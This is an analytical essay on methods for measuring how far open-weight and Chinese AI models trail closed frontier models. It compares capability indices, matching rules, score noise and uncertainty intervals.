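The study of Chinese models also measured the lag day by day, but Epoch used a simpler rule for a match, treating two models as equal if their scores were within 1 ECI point. Epoch dropped the first model in each country's series, LLaMA-65B for the US and Baichuan1-7B for China, because neither was likely to have been at the true frontier.

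The same index puts open-weight models three months behind and Chinese models seven months behind, over nearly the same years, even though the two groups overlap heavily. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, and Epoch says that the Chinese gap closely resembles the open-weight one. Both studies also find that the follower took 14 months to catch up with GPT-4, one of the longest lags.

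Meta is part of the explanation, because its models count as open-weight but not as Chinese. In September 2023, Meta's Llama 2 70B was already available and had an ECI of 113, while Baichuan2-13B, a Chinese model released that month, scored 102. The following summer, Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap between open and closed models until OpenAI released o1-mini in September 2024. Epoch rated Llama 3.1 405B on a par with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then the best closed model.

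That example also depends on the rule for a match. In the October table, Llama 3.1 405B scored 128 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 130. The difference was not statistically significant, so the two models counted as matched, but they would not have under the one-point rule in the Chinese study.

The studies also differ in how they treat results that have not yet been matched. Epoch's data included models from as late as December 2025, but no Chinese model in it had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April. Each day of that eight-month wait counted toward the Chinese average. The October study excluded any score that only closed models had reached. All these differences push the Chinese figure above the open-weight one, but the published averages do not show how much each contributes.

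### Can one number stand for many abilities?

Critics object to the units of a scale like the ECI and to the idea of a single ability. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ. A step from an IQ of 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as one from 115 to 130, and the size of an ECI point likewise depends on the statistical model's assumptions.

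The spacing of the ECI scale matters less for time-to-match, because a first crossing depends only on whether one score is at least as high as another. If we stretched the scale between 140 and 150 and squeezed it everywhere else, the models would stay in the same order, so the date of every first crossing and the lag between two particular models would not change. The spacing does affect the 8-point gap, the one-point rule and the October average, which gave equal weight to each ECI point.

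The ranking of the models is less certain, because it depends on which abilities the tests cover. In CAISI's May 2026 results, DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 800 overall and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 999, but V4-Pro was slightly ahead on all three mathematics tests. On PortBench, CAISI's private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4-Pro scored 44% and Opus 4.6 scored 60%. Someone who cared only about mathematics could say that DeepSeek had matched Opus 4.6 in 2.6 months, but it had not yet done so on PortBench.

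CAISI deals with this partly by fitting a separate scale for cyber tasks. It found GLM-5.2 similar to GPT-5.2 overall, which puts it about 6.2 months behind, and similar to Opus 4.6 on cyber, which puts it about 4.3 months behind. Epoch also publishes separate indices for some subjects. According to Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI*, Epoch usually keeps the difficulties and slopes from the general index and re-estimates each model's capability from the benchmarks in one domain. Epoch gives the example of a model with an ECI of 155 in general and 160 in mathematics. At 14 points a year, 5 points is about four months of progress at the frontier. A highly specialised model can have a low general ECI and still be very good at its speciality.

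The argument for combining benchmarks into a single number is that it uses all the available evidence. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that the index can compare models with no benchmark in common and infers the difficulty of each test from the results, so nobody has to decide that FrontierMath should count for more than a school mathematics competition. One strong result also has limited influence when a model has many other scores, so a developer cannot claim a match based on a single favourable test.

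There is good reason to prefer a fitted scale to an average with arbitrary weights, but a fitted scale still involves human judgement because somebody chooses the benchmarks. A collection with many mathematics tests will favour models that are good at mathematics. CAISI sets some weights explicitly. In May 2026 it gave equal weight to each of five domains, and to each benchmark within a domain. The nine benchmarks in its main table included three in mathematics but only one, ARC-AGI-2, in abstract reasoning. Counting just those nine, ARC-AGI-2 therefore had three times the weight of any one mathematics test.

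A combined scale seems the better choice for a general claim about who is ahead, since no single test covers enough abilities. The lag on tests of a specific ability is more relevant to a decision about one kind of risk, such as cyberattacks.

### Past scores can change

Epoch fits all the models and benchmarks together, so new results can change the scores of old models, even those that have no new results. The method has also changed since the May 2026 study, which used resampling to measure uncertainty. Epoch's current method is Bayesian. OpenAI's o3 had an ECI of 144.2 in the October 2025 table and 147.3 in the May 2026 one.

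A shift like this need not affect the lag. The May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1 rose by nearly as much as o3 between the same two tables, from 139.6 to 142.2, and still scored below o3. The lag changes when two models swap places. In the table for the Chinese study, Google's Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 152.0, so OpenAI had not yet matched Google's model. By May 2026, Epoch's scores for the two were 153.5 and 153.7. On those scores, OpenAI caught up on 11 December 2025, 23 days after Gemini 3 Pro's release.

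CAISI's scale can shift for the same reason, and its set of tests changes too. CAISI used 16 benchmarks for the scale in May 2026 and 15 in July, when ARC-AGI-2 was no longer in its main results. Lags calculated in May and July may therefore differ even if no developer released anything in between. To compare lags over time, analysts need to recalculate the earlier ones from the latest set of scores.

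## Which score counts as a match

Even within one edition of a benchmark's scores, the lag depends on the threshold. In the ECI table that Epoch AI published in May 2026, open-weight models reached 145 four months after closed models did, but took more than nine months to match them at 147. An analyst who wants to publish a single figure needs a rule for choosing the threshold or combining the lags at several thresholds.

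### Four matching rules

The simplest rule takes the follower's new record score as the threshold and looks up when the leader first reached it. *How far behind is open-source AI?* applies this rule to the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. The result is the follower's backward-looking lag on the day of the release. For example, GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026, and the first closed model to score that much was GPT-5.4, 3.4 months earlier. Haselhorst applies the same rule to the ECI, and Dborin's *Prediction* applies it to the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch's October 2026 result for cyber capability has the same form.

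Analysts can also fix a grid of thresholds in advance, such as every multiple of 5%, and calculate a lag at each one. Ihle (2026) did this for 17 benchmarks. With a grid, one release can produce several lags, because a new model often passes several thresholds at once. Epoch's October 2025 study averaged the lag over all the ECI scores that both parties had reached, which works like a grid with infinitely fine spacing.

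The record rule uses the leader's record scores as thresholds. For each record, the lag is the time from when the leader sets it to when the follower equals it. The 16 months between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B is one such lag.

Under the tie rule, the follower matches the leader once its score is close enough that the difference could be measurement error. Epoch's average of four months for early 2026 depends on this rule.

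### One table, eight thresholds

Here are the lags between closed and open-weight models at each whole ECI point from 145 to 152. All scores and dates come from the May 2026 edition.

| Threshold | First closed model | First open-weight model | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 145 | Gemini 2.5 Pro (25 March 2025) | Qwen3-235B Thinking (25 July 2025) | 4.0 |
| 146 | o3 and o4-mini (16 April 2025) | DeepSeek-V3.2 (1 December 2025) | 7.5 |
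| 147 | o3 (16 April 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (27 January 2026) | 9.4 |
| 148 | o3-pro (10 June 2025) | Kimi K2.5 (27 January 2026) | 7.6 |
| 149 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | GLM-5.1 (7 April 2026) | 8.0 |
| 150 | GPT-5 (7 August 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | 8.4 |
| 151 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | Kimi K2.6 (20 April 2026) | 5.0 |
| 152 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | None by 28 May 2026 | More than 6.3 |

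The lag nearly doubles between 145 and 146 because Qwen3-235B Thinking scored 145.8, and no open-weight model scored higher for four months. The lag falls from 8.4 months at 150 to 5.0 at 151 because GPT-5 scored exactly 150, and closed models took over three more months to reach 151. Kimi K2.6 passed both scores on the same day.

Several of these dates depend on tiny differences. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 145.07, so it is easy to overlook at 145. An analyst who missed it would start the clock with o3 and o4-mini and get 3.3 months instead of 4.0. In a later edition Epoch re-estimated the same model at 144.63, which is below the threshold, so there the first closed model at 145 is o3. GLM-5.1 missed 150 by 0.06 points. (Epoch's table has no entry for whether GLM-5.1's weights are public. The calculation here counts it as open-weight. Without it, Kimi K2.6 is the first match at 149 and the lag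 there is 8.4 months.)

A finer grid of thresholds would also have captured GPT-5 Pro, which raised the closed record to 150.2 in October 2025. At a threshold of 150.1, the lag is 6.4 months. The lag falls from 8.4 months at 150.0 to 5.0 months at 150.3, although 0.3 ECI points is not a meaningful difference in capability.

### Why the look-up rule gives the shortest lag

Suppose the follower's best score is *s*<sub>0</sub>, and on date *D* it releases a model with a higher score, *s*<sub>1</sub>. This release closes the lag at every threshold *s* above *s*<sub>0</sub> and up to *s*<sub>1</sub>.

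1. The follower reaches all of these thresholds on the same day, so *t*<sub>F</sub>(*s*) = *D* for each of them.
2. The leader's first crossing *t*<sub>L</sub>(*s*) cannot get earlier as *s* rises, because any model that reaches a score has also reached every lower score.
3. The lag *D* − *t*<sub>L</sub>(*s*) can therefore only fall or stay the same as *s* rises.
4. It is smallest at *s*<sub>1</sub>, which is the threshold that the look-up rule uses.

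Moonshot's score rose from 148.2 with Kimi K2.5 to 151.6 with Kimi K2.6. If Moonshot is the only follower counted, Kimi K2.6 matched GPT-5 after 8.4 months, GPT-5 Pro after 6.4 months and Gemini 3 Pro after 5.0 months. Under the look-up rule, only the 5.0-month lag counts. On the sawtooth plot of Moonshot's backward-looking lag, 8.4 months is the peak just before the release and 5.0 months is the low point just after it.

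Every threshold in a range gives the same lag if the leader covered the whole range in one step. DeepSeek-V3.2 raised the open-weight record from 145.8 to 146.5. Closed models had passed that whole range on 16 April 2025, so any threshold in it gives a lag of 7.5 months.

The look-up rule doesn't use any scores below the new top score, so if the follower skips a release, the lag for its next one doesn't change. If Moonshot had never released Kimi K2.5, it would not have reached 147 until Kimi K2.6, after 12.1 months instead of 9.4, but the look-up lag for Kimi K2.6 would still have been 5.0 months.

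The look-up rule takes the shortest lag that ends with each of the follower's releases, whereas the record rule takes the longest lag that begins with each of the leader's releases. When the leader raises its record from *r*<sub>0</sub> to *r*<sub>1</sub>, it reaches all the scores in between on the same date. The follower reaches *r*<sub>1</sub> last, so the lag is longest at that score, which is the threshold the record rule uses.

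The rules give these averages on the May 2026 table, for scores of 145 and above that open-weight models had reached by 28 May:

| Rule | Lags included, in months | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Look-up, for each record-setting open-weight model | 3.3, 7.5, 5.7, 8.0, 5.0 | 5.9 |
| Grid at 145, 146 and so on to 151 | 4.0, 7.5, 9.4, 7.6, 8.0, 8.4, 5.0 | 7.1 |
| Grid at 145.5, 146.5 and so on to 151.5 | 3.3, 9.4, 7.6, 8.0, 8.0, 5.0, 5.0 | 6.6 |
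| Record, for each closed record | 4.0, 9.4, 7.6, 8.4, 6.4 | 7.2 |

The look-up and record averages differ by 1.3 months on the same scores and dates. Moving the grid by half a point changes its average by half a month, so a difference of about half a month between two studies could come from where the grid was placed.

### A grid on real benchmarks

Epoch's table has an ECI for most important models. Individual benchmarks are missing scores for many more models, and Ihle's study shows that applying a grid to these benchmarks takes a lot of judgement.

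The study covers nine public and eight private benchmarks and takes most of its scores from Epoch's collection. Ihle usually placed a threshold every 5 percentage points, starting at 5%. The thresholds for METR's time horizons are task lengths in minutes, and those for ARC-AGI-2 are closer together because several models scored within a small range. For each threshold, Ihle found the first closed model and the first open-weight model to cross it, and dated the lag between them to the open-weight model's release. Ihle left out thresholds that no open-weight model had crossed.

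If the first closed model to reach a threshold was never tested, the measured lag starts too late and is too short. If the missing result is for the first open-weight model, the lag ends too late and is too long. For each threshold, the study therefore assesses whether the closed and open-weight models recorded as first would plausibly have been first if the benchmark's operators had tested every relevant model. It rejects the threshold if a major missing model would probably have changed the lag significantly.

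Claude Opus 4.7, a closed model from Anthropic, made these judgements, wrote a justification for each, and wrote nearly all the code. Ihle then reviewed the judgements and overruled some, always to accept a data point that Opus 4.7 had rejected, so the review removed none that it had accepted. Ihle also compared some of the final data with the raw scores, and published the data, code and justifications so that others could redo the selection. Ihle describes the choice of benchmarks as fairly conservative and the choice of data points within them as more liberal.

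The study also counts a pair of models only once per benchmark, even if the same two are first at several thresholds. Without this rule, a closed model that jumped 30 points at once and an open-weight model that later did the same would produce six data points, all with the same lag. The same pair can still appear on several benchmarks, as o1-preview and R1 do.

About 110 data points remained. In these data, open-weight models lagged by 8 to 10 months on the private benchmarks and 4 to 6 months on the public ones. The gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. Restricting the followers to Chinese models made little difference after Meta released Llama 3.1 in July 2024, but it made the gap notably larger before then.

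One data point for Kimi K2.5 is a lag of about ten months. This lag is measured at a threshold that no open-weight model had passed before, which is lower than the score Kimi K2.5 achieved on the test. Closed models had been at Kimi K2.5's own level for less than ten months.

A reader's question about DeepSeek's V4-Pro shows how the selection affects such long lags. CAISI had scored V4-Pro at 46% on ARC-AGI-2, but Ihle was reluctant to use that score because CAISI's test setting differed from the one used for the other results. The reader asked what would happen if V4-Pro had an official score of 40% or 52%. It would then pass several thresholds at once, with a lag of about five months behind the closed models of November 2025 and longer lags behind earlier models such as Grok 4. Ihle said that accepting some of these matches could depend on whether GLM-5.1 had been tested, but he leaned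 towards accepting them, "at least the highest ones".

This preference is reasonable, because an untested open-weight model is more likely to have passed the low thresholds than the high ones. But the highest thresholds that a release passes also have the shortest lags. If GLM-5.1 had passed a low threshold two weeks before V4-Pro, the true lag there would be two weeks shorter than the one measured with V4-Pro, but still longer than the lag at the highest thresholds. Rejecting the low threshold excludes that long lag. On benchmarks with results for few open-weight models, the grid rule may therefore give an answer closer to the look-up rule's.

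### What counts as a tie

A tie rule is easiest to understand as a margin added to the follower's score. If the analyst treats two models as level when they are within *m* points of each other, the lag runs from the date the leader first got more than *m* points above the follower's score. A larger margin can only move that date later, so it shortens the lag or leaves it unchanged. For Kimi K2.6, on the day of its release:

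| Margin in ECI points | First closed model above the margin | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1 | Gemini 3 Pro (18 November 2025) | 5.0 |
| 2 | GPT-5.2 (11 December 2025) | 4.3 |
| 3 | Claude Opus 4.6 (5 February 2026) | 2.4 |

Counting a score within three points as a match halves the lag. That margin would be easy to defend, since Epoch's published uncertainty interval for Kimi K2.6 runs from 148.4 to 159.3.

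For its four-month figure, Epoch counts the open-weight model as level if it comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resampled fits, rather than using a fixed margin. Resampling can move many models' scores up or down together, which widens every model's interval without making their order less certain. Epoch compares the two models within each fit, so any movement they share cancels out.

Under the 5% cutoff, the leader counts as ahead only if it is clearly better, so a follower that loses in 94% of the fits still counts as level. This is the right rule for finding how far back we have to go before the closed models were not clearly better. If we want to know when open-weight models had probably caught up, the cutoff should be nearer 50%. That is roughly the strict comparison, which raises Epoch's average from four months to six.

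### Choosing a rule

The look-up rule is useful for describing where the follower stands today. It gives the time since the leader reached the follower's current level, and it can be updated on the day of a release. It doesn't measure the gap in scores between the follower and the leader's best model. On the Artificial Analysis index, GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.4 at 51, but the best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

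A grid is the better way to measure how long only the leader had a given level of capability, because it includes the long waits as well as the short ones. The record rule suits questions about a particular model, such as how long it took an open-weight model to match GPT-5. It is therefore the natural choice for estimating how long the world has to prepare, provided the analyst includes unmatched records as unfinished waits.

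These quantities can even move in opposite directions. If a follower releases less often but makes bigger jumps, its look-up lag may fall while more capabilities stay out of its reach for longer. This may partly explain why *How far behind is open-source AI?* and Ihle report opposite trends. The tracking page shows the gap peaking at 9.8 months with DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and then narrowing to between 2 and 3.5 months, while Ihle finds that the gap was smallest a month after that peak and has grown since. The choice of benchmarks also matters, probably more. Haselhorst applied the look-up rule to the ECI and got a noticeably different curve from the one based on the Artificial Analysis index.

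Some rules are also easier for developers to exploit than others. According to Interconnects, a newsletter about AI, the leading Chinese open-weight developers have an incentive to always appear close behind the best closed models, so they may focus slightly more on benchmarks. The newsletter also calls it naive to attribute their position to overfitting alone, because the models are strong.

A developer with that incentive would prefer the look-up rule to a grid. Kimi K2.5 scored 148.22, just above o3-pro's 148.13, so its look-up lag was 5.7 months, counted from GPT-5. If it had scored 0.12 points lower, its lag would have been 7.6 months, counted from o3-pro. A little extra tuning on a few known tests could easily add 0.12 points. On the grid of whole ECI points, the lower score would have changed nothing, because Kimi K2.5 would still have been the first open-weight model past 147 and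 148.

The tie rule can also be abused, because a follower could look closer to the frontier by being tested less. A model with few test results has wide error bars, which make it harder to show that an older closed model was better. GLM-4.6's interval on the ECI is 14 points wide, compared with nine for DeepSeek-V3.2.

The record rule gives the follower the least influence over the result, since the leader's scores set all the thresholds. But it gives trivial and major records equal weight. GPT-5 Pro improved on GPT-5 by only 0.2 points, yet including its 6.4-month lag lowers the average across records from 7.4 months to 7.2. An analyst can also choose which of the leader's models to treat as the one to match, as people do when they describe a new release as matching GPT-4.

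### Does averaging over thresholds help?

Averaging the lag over several thresholds removes most of the arbitrariness of choosing one. The lags at individual thresholds in the table of whole ECI points range from 4.0 to 9.4 months, whereas moving the entire grid by half a point changed the average by only 0.5 months.

Averaging over scores also gives a larger lag than a look-up on the same data, by an amount that depends on how often the follower releases. Suppose the leader's frontier rises steadily at *r* points a month and the follower jumps by *J* points. The lags that this release closes are then spread evenly between the look-up lag and a value *J*/*r* months longer, so their average exceeds the look-up lag by *J*/(2*r*) months. At the recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, Moonshot's jump of 3.4 points equals 2.9 months of frontier progress, so the average should be about 1.5 months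 above the look-up lag. The actual average, with every score in the jump weighted equally, is 6.9 months, compared with a look-up lag of 5.0 months. The difference is larger than the formula gives because the leader's progress came in steps.

Adding thresholds does not add independent measurements, as with R1's several matches with o1-preview. The seven lags on the whole-point grid come from only five open-weight releases.

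The average also needs weights. Weighting each point equally favours large steps, so GPT-5's long lead at 150 has a large effect on the average. Removing duplicates, as Ihle does, gives a large step the same weight as a small one. Neither method is clearly right, because a benchmark point doesn't represent a fixed amount of capability. It would be sensible to publish the lag at each threshold along with the average.

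## Score noise and months without releases

Publishing the lag at every threshold still doesn't account for the error in each score. A tiny error can change a lag by months if the follower rarely releases a model.

### How long did Anthropic take to match GPT-5?

The answer depends on 0.11 points. These are the scores and intervals that Epoch AI published in May 2026 for GPT-5 and the next three Anthropic models to raise that company's best score:

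| Model | Release date | ECI | Interval | Months after GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 150.00 | 146.38 to 157.62 | |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 147.15 | 144.42 to 153.64 | 1.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 149.89 | 147.32 to 157.25 | 3.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 155.28 | 152.40 to 163.08 | 6.0 |

Anthropic took 3.6 months to match GPT-5 if its model's score of 149.89 counts as equal to GPT-5's 150, and 6.0 months if it doesn't. The 0.11-point difference is about three days of progress at the frontier's recent pace of 14 ECI points a year, but treating it as a real gap adds 73 days to the lag. Rounding the scores to whole points gives 3.6 months and can hide this choice.

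The data can't settle which answer is right, because Opus 4.5's interval is almost ten points wide. An earlier table, in Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, is more useful for judging the odds. It fixes GPT-5 at exactly 150, so the interval for Opus 4.5, 146.57 to 152.57, describes its position relative to GPT-5. Treated as a 90% interval, this corresponds to a standard error of about 1.8 points. If we apply that error independently to each of the Claude scores from May, the chances are roughly as follows:

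| First Anthropic model truly at GPT-5's level | Lag in months | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.7 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 3.6 | 45% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.0 | 49% |

The average of these is 4.7 months, which would put the match in late December 2025, when Anthropic released no new record model. The time-to-match is probably either 3.6 or 6.0 months, but we can't tell which.

### Why rare releases magnify errors

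If a follower improved continuously, a score error of ε points would shift its first crossing by ε/*r* months, where *r* is its pace in points per month. At 14 points a year, a one-point error would shift the crossing by about 26 days. But a follower's measured frontier only moves on release days, so a model that falls even slightly short of a threshold delays the match until the next release.

Suppose an evaluator scores all of a follower's models half a point too low. The follower improves by 14 points a year, in equal jumps, and we pick a threshold at random:

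| Time between releases | Size of each jump | Chance that the error changes the lag | Change in the lag if it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 points | 43% | 1 month |
| 3 months | 3.5 points | 14% | 3 months |
| 6 months | 7.0 points | 7% | 6 months |

The average error is about 0.4 months in every row. When releases are rare, most lags are exactly right, but a few are wrong by the whole wait between two models. This is why averaging over many thresholds helps and a lag based on one famous model is unreliable.

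The leader's release schedule matters in the same way when the threshold is the follower's score. If an error moves that score past one of the leader's records, the lag changes by the time between that record and the next one. In the May 2026 table, closed models as a group raised their record about every five weeks between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 Pro, while Anthropic alone raised its own about every two months. Lags measured against a group therefore tend to be less sensitive to small errors than lags between two developers. Haselhorst's *How far do open weights trail the frontier* charts how many months each record-setting OpenAI model was ahead of or behind Anthropic. Individual points on such a two-developer chart can easily be two months off.

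### The winner's curse

Score errors add bias as well as random scatter. The first model to cross a threshold is more likely than others to have had a lucky score, because luck helps a model cross first. Statisticians call this the winner's curse. A party with more tested models has more chances of a lucky score.

For example, if a developer's models all have true scores one standard error below a threshold, each model has a 16% chance of scoring above it. The chance that at least one does is 41% with three models and 58% with five.

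A lucky score for the leader makes its first crossing too early and the measured lag too long, while a lucky score for the follower makes the lag too short. If both improve at the same pace and evaluators test them equally often, the two biases cancel on average.

They don't cancel if evaluators test one party more often. To see how large the effect could be, suppose both parties improve by 14 points a year and every score has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1.8 points. Evaluators test two new models a month from the leader, and one every two months from the follower. For a fixed threshold, we can calculate the chance that each model is the first to score above it, and from that the average date of the first crossing. The dates here are in months after the party's underlying ability reaches the threshold:

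| | Leader | Follower |
|---|---|---|
| Average first crossing with exact scores | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| Average first crossing with noisy scores | −0.81 | 0.77 |
| Change due to noise | −1.06 | −0.23 |

Noise brings the leader's crossing forward by a month and the follower's by a week, so the measured lag is 0.8 months too long. If we swapped the two testing rates, noise would make the lag 0.8 months too short.

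Comparisons of closed and open-weight models probably resemble the first case more often. Epoch's May table includes at least nine closed models released between 5 February and 23 April 2026 that scored 155 or more. The main open-weight models scored in that period were GLM-5, GLM-5.1 and Kimi K2.6. The bias could go the other way on a leaderboard that tests dozens of open-weight models and only a few closed ones.

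Under the record rule, the threshold is the leader's highest score so far, so noise that inflates that score also raises the threshold. If a leader has three equally good models and each score has a standard error of 1.8 points, the highest of the three scores will on average be 1.5 points above the models' true ability. A follower improving by 14 points a year needs 1.3 months to cover those extra points.

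Testing one model in several settings and keeping the best score has a similar effect. In the table for its October 2025 study, Epoch AI scored GPT-5 at 150.00 with medium reasoning effort and 148.45 with high effort. More reasoning probably didn't make the model worse, so most of the difference is likely to be noise, and choosing the higher score would include that noise in the record. Later editions of the table give GPT-5 a single score.

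An evaluator can reduce the bias by rerunning the first model that crossed a threshold and using only the new score, which is as likely to be too low as too high. This reduces the bias from errors that change from run to run, but not from a test that happens to suit one model.

### The adjacent-model bracket

Models from two parties rarely have the same score, so the date when the leader was level with the follower usually falls between two of the leader's releases. scaling01 handles this with an adjacent-model bracket, calculating one lag from the leader's model just below the follower's score and another from the model just above it.

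Kimi K3, from 16 July 2026, had a preliminary ECI of 155.53, between the scores of two OpenAI models:

1. GPT-5.3-Codex, from 5 February, scored slightly lower. Counting from its release gives 5.29 months.
2. GPT-5.4 Pro, from 5 March, scored higher. Counting from its release gives 4.37 months.

The second figure is the usual time-to-match, since GPT-5.4 Pro was the first US model at or above K3's score. It probably understates how far K3 was behind, because the leader had made most of the progress between the two models before 5 March. The first figure probably overstates it, because K3 was slightly better than GPT-5.3-Codex. scaling01 also interpolates between the two dates in proportion to the scores, which gives 5.27 months because K3's score was only about 2% of the way from the lower score to the higher one.

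The bracket is 0.92 months wide because OpenAI released the two models 28 days apart. It is not a confidence interval, and it would be just as wide if K3's score were known exactly. scaling01 gives that score a 90% interval of 153.87 to 158.21. On Epoch's May scores, the first closed model at or above 153.87 came out on 11 December 2025, and the first at or above 158.21 came out on 23 April 2026. So the lag could be anywhere from 2.8 to 7.1 months, even if the closed models' scores are exact.

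A small change can also move K3 into another bracket. In the May table GPT-5.3-Codex scored 155.89, which is higher than K3's 155.53. With that score it becomes the model just above K3, and the previous US record, GPT-5.2 Pro from December, becomes the one just below. The bracket is then 5.3 to 7.1 months, which touches scaling01's only at one end. (K3's score comes from a later calculation, so this mixture of editions only illustrates how sensitive the bracket is.)

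The same method works when the follower's models lie on either side of the threshold. GPT-5's score falls between those of Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6, so the bracket for Anthropic's lag is 3.6 to 6.0 months. Interpolation gives 3.6 months because Opus 4.5 scored just below GPT-5. If Opus 4.5 had scored 150.11 instead of 149.89, the interpolated lag would have been 3.5 months, but the ordinary time-to-match would have fallen from 6.0 months to 3.6.

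Interpolation and fitted trend lines both remove most of the sensitivity to tiny errors. However, interpolation can give a date when the developer had no model at the required level. That is acceptable for comparing two developers' underlying progress, but less suitable for estimating how long defenders had before a capability became available, because people can only use released models.

### Models that nobody tested

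Ihle's study had to allow for untested models, which can make the lag too short if they are the leader's and too long if they are the follower's. An untested model causes this error only if it would have been its developer's first to cross the threshold. The size of the error is the time until that developer's next tested model that crosses it.

If Epoch had never tested Opus 4.6, the first Anthropic model above GPT-5 would have been Sonnet 4.6, released 12 days later, and the strict lag would have been 6.4 months instead of 6.0. Leaving out a leader's model can also change the lag. Without Gemini 3 Pro, the first closed model above Kimi K2.6 would have been GPT-5.2, and K2.6's lag on its release day would have been 4.3 months instead of 5.0.

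DeepSeek's V4-Pro came out on 24 April 2026, four days after Kimi K2.6, but had no ECI score in Epoch's May table. It could have shortened the open-weight lag only by scoring above 153.45, because Gemini 3 Pro was the first closed model to reach every score from K2.6's 151.60 up to that point. CAISI put V4-Pro about eight months behind the frontier, roughly at GPT-5's level, so the missing score was unlikely to change the lag much.

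Missing scores are more common among the newest models. Epoch AI can't rate a model until it has enough results, and independent evaluators need time to produce them. Haselhorst's chart first appeared without GLM-5.2 because Epoch had not scored it yet. When Epoch adds the missing scores, the latest lag can drop without a new release.

Withheld models are a more lasting problem. Epoch notes that the leading closed developers sometimes hold back their most capable models for safety, commercial or competitive reasons, and that this may make the measured gap too small. One example is Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which scaling01 put at 161, while the highest score in Epoch's May table was 159.35. Including that estimate would widen the score gap to Kimi K2.6 from 7.8 points to 9.4. It wouldn't change K2.6's backward-looking lag, because K2.6 scored 151.60, which other closed models had passed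 months earlier. Mythos Preview would affect the lag only when a follower got close to its level.

Analysts can test how much missing scores matter by adding a plausible score for each important missing model and recalculating the lag. The missing scores are harmless if the lag hardly changes, but if it changes by months, analysts should publish both results or drop that threshold.

### From score errors to intervals in months

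Because the lag jumps from one release date to another, the usual formulas for combining errors don't work well. It is better to simulate the whole calculation many times:

1. Create a new set of scores that is consistent with the uncertainty, by resampling the data and refitting the scale or by drawing from a Bayesian fit.
2. Work out both parties' first crossings again, using every tested model and not just the two that crossed first in the original data.
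3. Calculate the lag. If the follower never crosses, record it as an unfinished wait.
4. Repeat this thousands of times. The 5th and 95th percentiles of the results give a 90% interval in months.

In a bootstrap, an analyst repeatedly resamples the data and calculates a curve of lags over time for each resampled dataset. The range of these curves at each date forms a bootstrap band.

The errors that a bootstrap interval covers depend on what the analyst resamples. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports 95% bootstrap intervals for scores on WeirdML, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning tasks. These intervals reflect how much results vary between runs, typically five per model on each of 19 tasks, but not how the ranking might change with a different set of tasks. Epoch's May 2026 method resamples scores from the full collection of benchmarks, so its intervals also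 cover some of the uncertainty about which benchmarks a model happens to have been tested on.

As with Epoch's 5% cutoff, analysts must compare models within the same simulated dataset so that shared errors cancel. In the May table, the intervals for GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 correspond to standard errors of roughly 3.4 and 3.0 points. If these errors were independent, the difference between the two models would have a standard error of 4.6 points. With a correlation of 0.85, it would be 1.8, the figure from Epoch's earlier table. Comparing two published intervals by eye can therefore make a clear lead look uncertain.

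Epoch AI's current Bayesian method simplifies some comparisons because the scores of the two models that anchor the scale, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5, have no uncertainty. This helps explain why o3's interval was ten points wide in May but about three in the edition used for Epoch AI's later study of the frontier's pace. When neither model in a pair is an anchor, comparing them still requires the joint results of the fit.

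Simulation doesn't remove the winner's curse. A bootstrap adds more noise to scores that luck may already have inflated, so the best resampled score tends to be even higher. A Bayesian fit can counteract this if its prior pulls extreme scores towards those of similar models, especially when there is little evidence for them. But Epoch's priors on capabilities are wide and flat, so they have almost no such effect.

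The interval also depends on the statistical model being reasonable. In *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026) point out that AI benchmark data often differs from the data in human testing, the field IRT comes from. If the model is wrong, refitting it to thousands of resampled datasets will repeat the mistake.

### What the published ranges mean

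Several published lags come with a range, but few of these ranges are intervals for errors in the scores:

| Estimate | Lag in months | What the range or second figure represents |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, October 2025 | 3.5 (1.1 to 5.3) | 90% confidence interval |
| Epoch AI, open-weight models, May 2026 | 4, or 6 | Two rules for what counts as a match |
| Epoch AI, Chinese models | 7 (4 to 14) | Smallest and largest gaps since 2023 |
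| scaling01, Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 | Release dates of the two adjacent models |
| scaling01, Chinese models reaching Mythos Preview | 11 (8.7 to 14.4) | 90% band around a forecast |
| AISI, GLM-5.2 on cyber | 4 to 7 | Different kinds of cyber test |

Epoch's October 2025 study is the clearest example of an uncertainty interval on a measured lag. Its data are compatible with open-weight models being anywhere from five weeks to more than five months behind. The May 2026 study used resampling to decide which models matched, but its published 90% interval, 7 to 11 points, is for the score gap, not the four-month lag.

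scaling01's forecast does give an interval in months, but the calculation holds Mythos Preview's score at 161. scaling01's own 90% interval for that score runs from 158 to 166. At Moonshot's fitted pace of 13.8 points a year, a follower would need seven months to get from the bottom of that range to the top. The forecast's whole published interval is only 5.7 months wide, so it leaves out what may be the largest source of uncertainty.

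## Trend lines in place of matched models

An analyst can fit a straight line to each party's record-setting models and measure the horizontal distance between the lines instead of matching individual models. scaling01 prefers this method because it treats both parties alike and shows how fast the lag is growing or shrinking.

Let *t* be the date in years. The leader's line is *a*<sub>L</sub> + *b*<sub>L</sub>*t* and the follower's is *a*<sub>F</sub> + *b*<sub>F</sub>*t*. The slopes *b*<sub>L</sub> and *b*<sub>F</sub> are each party's pace in points per year.

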